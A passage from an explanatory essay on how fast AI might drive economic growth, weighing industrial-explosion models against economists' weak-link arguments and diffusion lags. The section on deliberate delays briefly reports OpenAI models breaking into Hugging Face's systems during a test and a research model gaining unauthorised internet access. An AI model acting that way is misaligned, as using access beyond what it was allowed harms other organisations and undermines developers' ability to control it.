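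In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, even free energy raises the maximum rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the economy is then limited by how quickly it can make steel, machine tools and other capital goods.

Keeping methods fixed could also make the estimates too high. Input-output tables record what companies buy, but not what experienced workers know about keeping old equipment running. Robots would have to learn that, and the first automated versions of many factories would probably break down often.

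### Would there be enough advanced chips?

Robots need computing power as well as bodies. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots at a time. At that rate, 420 million robots working at once would need about 110 million chips. The assumption comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be about 100 times too high or too low. The test with ten times the computing power covers only part of that range.

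Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI and robots build chip factories, whose chips then run more AI and robots. But advanced chip factories take years to build and fine-tune. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it sells only a few dozen of its most advanced type each year. Binder's transition model groups industries so broadly that it could fail to show a shortage of these machines.

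So far, chip supply has grown faster than an industrial explosion would require. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold in two and a half years. Some of this growth came from better designs and from factories that switched to AI chips, so it doesn't show that companies can build new chip factories at the same pace.

Robot makers could work around a chip shortage by using older chips, which are easier to make and could control many robots, though they would use more electricity. Smaller AI models could also handle routine jobs. A shortage therefore seems more likely to slow the first few doublings than to stop an industrial explosion.

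### Who would reinvest, and who would allow it?

Doubling every year also requires owners to reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that if they reinvested only half, output would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services available to people. He expects competition to push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

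Binder's Forethought paper *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* argues that government attempts to forbid an industrial explosion would be unstable, mainly because of competition. If one US state banned the robots needed for it, companies could build in the next. If the whole country banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. The paper argues that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

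A global ban would be hard to maintain if automated factories could run anywhere, but controlling the supply of chips might make it easier. Forethought lists the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as important to the chip supply chain. If their governments worked together, they could limit how many robots other countries could run, at least until those countries learned to make equally good chips.

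Ordinary delays could also slow growth without any ban. If L is the average number of years between paying for equipment and using it, the growth rate is roughly

g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

where g₀ is the rate with no delay. Starting from 0.79, a five-year delay lowers growth to 0.24 and a ten-year delay lowers it to 0.16, or about 17% a year.

Waiting for a permit does less damage than leaving a factory half-built, because the owner hasn't yet paid for most of the equipment. Companies could limit the damage further by applying years ahead, but they would have to request many times the capacity they needed at the time. Governments would have to approve those projects based on forecasts, and neighbors could still challenge them in court. The SunZia power line took 17 years to plan and permit. Where projects can take that long, energy output would be very unlikely to double within five years, even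 with unlimited robots.

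## Why do many economists expect much slower growth?

The case against explosive growth rests partly on slow permits and construction, but many economists also expect even very capable AI to leave some essential work to people, which would hold back the rest of the economy. They mostly predict growth of 2–5% a year for the next decade or two, while some models built by AI researchers predict more than 20%. The two sides largely agree on the theory and differ mainly on how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

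### What both sides accept

In the standard growth model, output depends on capital and labor:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

In the formula Y = AK^αL^(1−α), Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and α is about a third. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26% (2 to the power ⅓), because there are too few people to run the new machines. If machines can do all the work, labor drops out and the formula becomes Y = AK. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build more of them.

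The economists Moll and Imas, both skeptics, readily admit in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that nothing in this theory limits growth to single digits. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, though automating only research might not.

### Weak links

Skeptics doubt that automation will be complete soon. For example, an economy might have ten kinds of work, each with a tenth of the workers and a tenth of the spending, and machines might learn to do unlimited amounts of all but nursing.

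How much richer this makes people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. At zero, people want nursing and everything else in fixed proportions, so extra cars are worthless without extra nurses. At 1 or above, enough of everything else can make up for any shortage of nurses. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/N)

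where X is the amount of each automated kind of work, N is the amount of nursing, and both start at 1. As X becomes enormous, 0.9/X shrinks to nothing and output approaches 10. Unlimited amounts of 90% of the work therefore make this economy at most ten times as productive, just as in Amdahl's law.

That limit assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all became nurses as good as the existing ones, N would also rise to 10 and output could reach 100. The table shows the limits for other elasticities.

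| Elasticity of substitution | Highest output if displaced workers stay idle | Highest output if they all become nurses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Economists call nursing a weak link in this economy. The economist Michael Kremer built a well-known model of weak links in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that Kremer named it the O-ring model after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

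### The Baumol effect

As the other nine kinds of work become almost free, people in this economy spend nearly all their money on nursing. This is the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts to whatever stays scarce. The economist William Baumol illustrated it in the 1960s with live music. A string quartet takes as long to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

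The Baumol effect slows measured growth because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. If software output doubles in a year when software makes up 2% of spending, the doubling adds about two percentage points to growth. If software then becomes so cheap that its share falls to 0.5%, another doubling adds only half a point.

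Coey (2025) gives an example in which growth stops. At first, half of all workers write code and half build houses, and people want code and houses in fixed proportions. As coders become more productive, workers move into construction until almost everyone builds houses. Output doubles, then stops growing. The example assumes that productivity in construction never improves, but capable robots would improve it.

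This effect appears in data on computers. The share of US business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share should fall as computing power grows if the elasticity is below 1.

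### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, of Stanford, built the most detailed weak-link model of AI and growth. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace labor find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks must be harder to substitute for one another than these estimates suggest, because the studies also count companies switching tasks from people to machines.

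To fit the model to past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate when companies had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth since then.

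In the model, automation makes research more productive, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, this feedback loop works very slowly. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. Whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep a few makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

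In a second version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti regard these versions as extremes. The slow version assumes that AI will automate work no faster than tractors and computers did, which looks doubtful for software and mathematics after 2026. The fast version assumes that nursing and construction will improve like computer manufacturing, which robots are nowhere near achieving. The historical estimates are also fragile. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

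They also calculate that if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, and such work earns a third of national income, output would get a one-time boost of only 18%. This assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and doubled the labor available there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast, but they doubt that this will soon produce the double-digit economic growth that Dario Amodei and others at AI companies have predicted. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. At the higher rate, people would be a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

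Moll and Imas consider 4–5% annual growth a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more, though they stress that it isn't a forecast. Growth of 4–5% would still be at least twice the usual American rate. They argue that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold at once.

| Assumption | What could make it fail |
| --- | --- |
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | Robots improve slowly, or companies adopt AI slowly |
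| People keep spending heavily on what machines make | Spending shifts to messy jobs, human company or scarce materials |
| Somebody buys the output, and companies invest to produce it | Households lose income, or owners consume their profits |
| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value | Attackers gain more from AI than defenders do |
| AI automates research, and technology advances explosively | Experiments take time, and ideas get harder to find |

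The assumption about spending again involves the Baumol effect. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that people will spend more of their income on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. These could include some kinds of care or teaching, and handmade goods, which even a perfect robot couldn't supply. If such things took up most spending, growth would depend on how much human work went into them.

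Under the Y = AK formula, growth equals the share of output that owners reinvest, multiplied by output per dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year and 5% of capital wears out. Reinvesting a fifth of output gives growth of only 1.6% a year, while reinvesting three-fifths gives 15%. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth unless owners reinvest much more or each dollar of capital produces much more output. Binder's growth rates rely on both. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), *Saving for the Machines*, studies the same question. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that the difference between 11.7% and 2.2% growth depends on how saving responds to automation.

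The list makes fast growth look less likely than it is, because the five assumptions are probably linked and may not all be necessary. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only 33% of the time, but AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably also speed up research. Fast growth may not require explosive technological progress, since Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough. The first two assumptions are harder to do without.

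Moll has also bet on slow growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of his wager with the philosopher William MacAskill, in which Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. MacAskill wins if US output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Using the peak as the baseline means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Three other people joined on the same terms, bringing the total stakes to $300,000.

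At odds of four to one, Moll's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is below 20%. The bet doesn't test the 4–5% baseline, because Moll would win even if growth averaged 10% a year until 2033.

Some economists do model growth fast enough for MacAskill to win. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. Charles Jones also coauthored the slow forecast with Tonetti, so the forecasts depend more on the choice of assumptions than on which camp an economist belongs to.

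### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

The best-known low estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize that year, calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. The calculation multiplies four numbers. According to Price of Thinking, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of work tasks and that companies could profitably automate about a quarter of those soon. He put the average saving in labor costs at 27%, and labor made up a little over half of the cost of the tasks:

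0.20 × 0.25 × 0.27 × 0.54 ≈ 0.7% over ten years

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much. When they instead compared AI with earlier technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the gap between the two formula-based estimates to their different inputs.

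AI has since overtaken several of Acemoglu's assumptions:

- The share of tasks that AI could affect came from judgments about the chatbots of 2023. Agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.
- The share worth automating reflected the costs of the time, but the cost of running a model of a given ability has since fallen roughly tenfold a year.
- The 27% saving came from experiments in which AI assisted people, and agents can now do some whole tasks alone.
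- Acemoglu left out major scientific discoveries by AI, which he thought unlikely to matter within ten years. AI has already made such discoveries in mathematics, though they have yet to affect output much.

His caution about physical work has held up better, because robots still can't do most of it.

Doubling each of the first three numbers would raise the estimate eightfold, to about 0.6 percentage points a year. That would be a large change for a rich country, but far from explosive growth. But the formula is meant for small changes and leaves out machines that build more machines, so it can't be used to judge whether explosive growth is possible.

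### Models in which growth explodes

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, includes weak links and still produces very fast growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output grows more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth passes 30% a year once AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. The model's elasticity of substitution is about 0.61, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use.

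The formula behind the nursing table shows roughly how this can happen. With an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited work on 30% of tasks could raise output about 2.5-fold if the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Output would grow 20% a year if that took five years, but only about 3% a year if it took 30. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise about 1.7-fold, which is 11% a year over five years and less than 2% over 30. Weak links limit the total rise in output, but how fast output grows on the way there also depends on the speed of automation.

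Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers can't change tasks. Output still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

But the model's short-term predictions are poor. It calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 alone, many times what companies actually spent, and predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also leaves out the robots needed for manual work and the time companies need to adopt AI. These omissions matter a lot because the fast growth it predicts depends on automation happening within a few years. Potlogea and Ho see their results as a reason to doubt anyone who is confident in either direction.

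Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI workers would differ from human workers because companies could make more of them by investing, just as they buy more machines. If an economy doubled both its machines and its workers, output would at least double. The AI workers would also find new ideas, which would raise output further and pay for still more workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This conclusion is fairly weak because several obstacles that couldn't stop growth individually might still slow it a lot together. They also assume AI that can broadly replace human labor, which the skeptics expect to take decades.

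The Foundation for American Innovation objects that a small change in one assumption can reverse the results of such models. If doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, growth accelerates toward infinity, and if it less than doubles output, growth slows down. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for infinite growth, but growth can pass 30% without accelerating forever. If doubling the inputs exactly doubles output, growth can stay high for as long as owners keep reinvesting and materials last.

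*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) answers the weak-link argument most directly. It models research in different industries as a network, where progress in one helps the others. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 7% improvement, then 4.9%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 33%. But if better software also speeds up chip research, and better chips make the next software improvement four points larger, each 10% leads to 11% and progress accelerates. Higher output strengthens the loop by paying for more research.

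In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Actual growth would hit physical limits first, but the result shows that a little automation in other sectors can have a large effect on growth when industries reinforce each other. Weak links don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

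That condition is the main point in dispute. Jones and Tonetti estimate that companies have automated about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. In a model fitted to that history, automation overcomes weak links slowly, but if the model assumes fast enough automation, it overcomes almost any of them. The growth models also tend to assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible when AI creates enormous numbers of researchers, because they can divide up the work only so far. The paper still predicts that automated research will cause a technological explosion.

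It is also unclear whether the tasks that machines can't do are essential. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without it, and calls other work supplementary. Mining and electrical repair are probably bottlenecks. Live theater might not be, since factories and power plants could multiply without more actors. If people did only supplementary work, they might still have jobs without holding back the rest of the economy.

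### What GDP leaves out

Both camps usually measure growth with gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output. Because GDP weights each product by what people spend on it, a large physical change can have a small effect on measured growth. Suppose a country spends 2% of GDP on electricity and the price halves within a decade, which would count as transformative by the test proposed earlier for energy. Customers save 1% of GDP, which adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth until they find new uses for the cheap power.

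Robots could also transform work without causing explosive growth. Suppose physical labor earns a third of national income, and robots take over half of that labor at almost no cost. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and no change in the amount of other machinery, output rises by about 8% if displaced workers stay idle and 25% if they all find other work. Even the 25% gain, spread over 15 years, adds only about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would be much faster if robots also built more factories, as in Binder's calculations.

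GDP is even worse at measuring medical progress. A drug that cures a chronic disease might replace years of hospital care, so health spending could fall even though patients are much better off. Extra years of healthy life don't count as output. If AI cured several major diseases by 2040, the economic statistics might barely show it.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) argues that GDP currently overstates AI's immediate contribution because it includes huge spending on data centers that have not yet made anyone more productive. GDP also understates AI's wider benefits. For example, companies often record the cost of training models as an ordinary expense, so official figures don't count it as investment in a lasting asset.

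Economists could therefore be right about GDP growth of 3–5% while technologists are right about cheap power and new cures. But GDP would reflect an industrial explosion in which output of steel, machinery and power plants doubled every year or two, because statisticians already count all three.

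## How long do new technologies take to spread?

How quickly machines take over work depends on what they can do and on diffusion, the spread of a technology from first working use to general use. American factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. AI is spreading faster, especially among programmers, but although companies now produce far more code, their output of finished software has so far grown much less. AI developers have also begun to slow their own work deliberately, though their pauses have probably delayed progress by only days or weeks.

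### Four stages

Estimates of how long a technology takes often differ because they measure different stages. The first stage is invention, when somebody shows that the technology works. The second is the first useful product that customers can buy. During adoption, more people and companies start using the technology, and during reorganization, they rearrange their work to suit it. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, took 11 years to get from a working cathode to a product in 1991. It then took another 33 years, until 2024, for electric cars to reach a fifth of world car sales.

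### How factories electrified

The best-known case is electricity, which the Stanford economist Paul David studied in 1990, when people were wondering why computers hadn't raised productivity. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had practical light bulbs by 1879, and the first central power stations opened in 1881. But by the turn of the century, only 3% of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. That share in factories reached 50% in about 1920, when the gains in productivity also began, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper.

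Many steam-powered factories still worked well, so their owners had little reason to scrap them. In these factories, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so builders packed the machines around the engine in tall, sturdy buildings. Early adopters of electric motors often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This brought almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

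The gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers also had to learn new ways to organize production, hiring and training, mostly by trial and error. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

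Reorganization goes faster in a growing industry. If an industry isn't growing and its factories last 40 years, owners replace 2.5% of them each year, so it takes 20 years for half of them to have the new design. If the industry instead doubles every five years, half of its factories are new after five years, even if no old ones close. An industrial explosion would therefore spread new factory designs quickly.

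David pointed out that 1990 was about as long after the microprocessor as 1900 was after the light bulb, and suggested that the payoff from computers might still be coming. He later defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* against skeptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. US productivity growth did speed up in 1996, about 25 years after the microprocessor, but only for eight years. A 25-year wait after the release of ChatGPT would end in 2047, and a 40-year wait in 2062.

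### Adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. Newer technologies arrived much sooner. The average lag was over a century for steamships, but about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, again with shorter lags for newer technologies.

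Part of the decline in lags may come from the data, since a technology invented in 1970 couldn't have shown a 50-year lag by the time Comin and Hobijn studied it. In addition, many of the newest technologies in these datasets handle information, so their short lags may be a poor guide to how quickly robots or nuclear reactors would spread.

An adoption lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore estimates both how late each technology arrived in each country and how intensively people use it. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's data, developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

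ChatGPT had almost no lag by the first measure, because people in most countries could use it within months of its release. Differences in AI's effects will depend far more on how intensively people use it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's economic effects depend on useful products and on people changing how they work, both of which take time however fast AI itself improves.

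Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organizations have good reason to be careful with newer ones. Epic, a medical records company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when used in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent success came from cases that doctors had already spotted.

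Organizations also know many things that nobody has written down. AI developers may have to learn these separately in each industry, or even in each company, and privacy rules can stop them from sharing what they learn. Regulation, including US approval of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, adds delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified this argument more than they have changed it. They now stress that "normal" doesn't mean inconsequential or predictable, according to TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*. But in his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan still expects the transformative effects to arrive "over decades."

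Narayanan and Kapoor's general point about reorganization is well supported, but some of their evidence is out of date. Their essay said that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but AI now writes over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that institutions change slowly but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down how much AI will eventually change.

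### AI as a new employee

By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, 40% of US adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after they went on widespread sale. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and most people used AI rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that AI assisted with just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More than a billion people now use AI, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much work it does.

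Spending is a better measure of heavy use. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year, to about $10 billion by the end of 2025. Few companies have grown that fast, though $10 billion is only about 0.03% of US output. Amodei thinks AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, because large companies put it through legal and security reviews before using it.

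The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replies that AI workers should be easier to take on than people. They could read all of a company's documents in minutes and share what they learned with every other copy, and an employer could copy a worker it had already vetted. Companies constantly hire skilled people without rebuilding the office, so on this view, adoption is slow mostly because the models still lack abilities the job requires.

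Countries have absorbed large numbers of skilled workers within a few years. Unusually well-educated immigrants from the former Soviet Union raised Israel's population by about 12% between 1990 and 1994. Most found work fairly soon, but many engineers and doctors started in jobs far below their training. AI workers wouldn't need housing or language lessons, but employers might be just as slow to trust them with important decisions.

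The comparison with new employees is strongest for jobs that people already do on a computer. Replacing expensive labor with cheap AI in these jobs saves money at once, whereas replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little. But an AI system that only takes over an existing job is still like the motor attached to the old shafts. A company designed around thousands of AI workers that never tire would probably divide up its work quite differently. AI could help plan this reorganization, and new companies could start without the old structure.

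### Evidence from programming

Programming is a good test because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

Amdahl's law could explain why programmers who write code 2.8 times as fast produce only 1.3 times as many releases. The numbers fit if writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release and the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with customers, takes as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be worth less than what programmers wrote before.

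Developers can produce more code with AI without its quality falling. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. They doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that the company later undid didn't rise.

The most dramatic results come from rewriting existing programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent, now more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that this would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the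 project went roughly three to seven times as fast.

AI is well suited to rewriting old software because the existing program already shows what the new one has to do. New products have no such model to copy, so the speed of these rewrites is a poor guide to how fast companies can invent them. But old software is one reason banks and government offices change slowly, and cheap rewrites could remove that obstacle.

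### Deliberate delays

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal OpenAI test. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It halted training of its most capable models again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on October 1, with no internet access for frontier models.

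OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers didn't wait long for a replacement.

Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

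A delay can matter a lot in a race between companies but have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run should start with better ones in January.

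Amodei also proposes requiring a company that develops a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Such a rule lengthens each cycle of the software feedback loop. If a company waited 75 days after each of five successive models and made no progress during the waits, the sixth would arrive about a year late. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models.

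| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August pause | Over | Up to two weeks for most of the affected training |
| OpenAI's September pause | Over | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Under way | Two or three days |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic's experiment | Two weeks for full automation of AI research, four for nearly all office work |
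| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Proposed | About two months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 for office work |
| US ban on superintelligent AI | Proposed | Depends on how long it lasts and what other countries do |
| International slowdown | Proposed | Many years |

The modeled figures are Lifland's median estimates and are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the rule covers every improved model, and a rule with exceptions would delay AI less. The estimate for the longer period also assumes that the period starts in January 2027.

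The US ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban in one country might not delay the technology worldwide for long. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese developers could reach today's American level within about a year. They might then slow down too, without American models to learn from.

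In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement. Of these measures, only such an agreement or a long-lasting ban would be likely to move the arrival of advanced AI from one decade to the next.

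### Fixed delays and delays that grow

Some delays last about as long for one project as for a thousand, while others get longer as there is more to build. A rough formula for the total time is

T = F + N/R

where F is the fixed delay, N is the number of things to build and R is how many builders can finish each year. Suppose a country wants 100 power plants, each needs a permit that takes four years, and officials can consider all the applications at once. If construction crews finish ten plants a year, the program takes 14 years. If robots raise that to 50 a year, it takes six, and permits account for two-thirds of the time.

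| Delay | Effect of building twice as much |
| --- | --- |
| Following patients in a drug trial, or aging a battery | None, if tests run at the same time |
| Waiting period for a new AI model | None, though it repeats with each model |
| Permits and legal reviews | Little, if offices have enough staff or AI to help them |
| Making robots, transformers and power lines | Takes twice as long, unless factories and crews also multiply |
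| Redesigning workplaces | Takes longer, unless AI can plan many redesigns at once |

Faster growth also increases the output lost to a delay of a given length. If growth starts a year late, output at any later date is about 2% lower in an economy growing 2% a year, and 50% lower in one that doubles every year. Companies and governments in the faster-growing economy would therefore have a much stronger reason to speed up permits and reviews.

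## In what order might the breakthroughs come?

A delay to one technology holds back only the technologies that depend on it. If fusion takes until 2050, for example, robots can still run on solar power. Clumsy robots, however, would delay almost everything that people have to build. In most published scenarios, AI research comes first and the physical economy follows, after a gap that ranges from a year to several decades.

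### Which advances depend on which

1. Automated AI research can come first. Developers can test new training methods on chips they already own, so they need no new factories to begin.
2. Mathematics and software can speed up at about the same time, because a computer can check many of the results.
3. Capable robots need better AI more than better bodies, since human operators already do useful work through today's robots. Jobs that depend on touch may need better hands too. None of this requires fusion.
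4. New materials need laboratories as well as AI. The first capable robots don't have to wait for them, because manufacturers can build robots from existing materials.
5. Cheap solar power needs construction more than discovery. Panels and batteries already work, and they get cheaper as factories make more. Robots could speed up installation.
6. New chips need both power and factories. A better design is no use until a plant can make it and a data center has the electricity to run it.
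7. Factories that build factories need capable robots, then more machinery and metal. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder finds that energy is the slowest essential industry to expand.
8. Fusion can come last. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that today's energy sources produce the energy used to build them in about a year, so an industrial explosion could start without fusion.

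The later steps also help the earlier ones, since an industrial explosion would supply AI with more energy and chips, as Forethought points out.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains why forecasters who accept this order can still disagree about dates. Some obstacles, such as scarce chips, slow AI itself, while others, such as the time it takes to build a factory, slow its effect on the economy. If both kinds are serious, progress takes decades, as AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then improves again. If only the second kind is serious, AI can become far more capable than people before the physical world has changed much.

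### AI 2027

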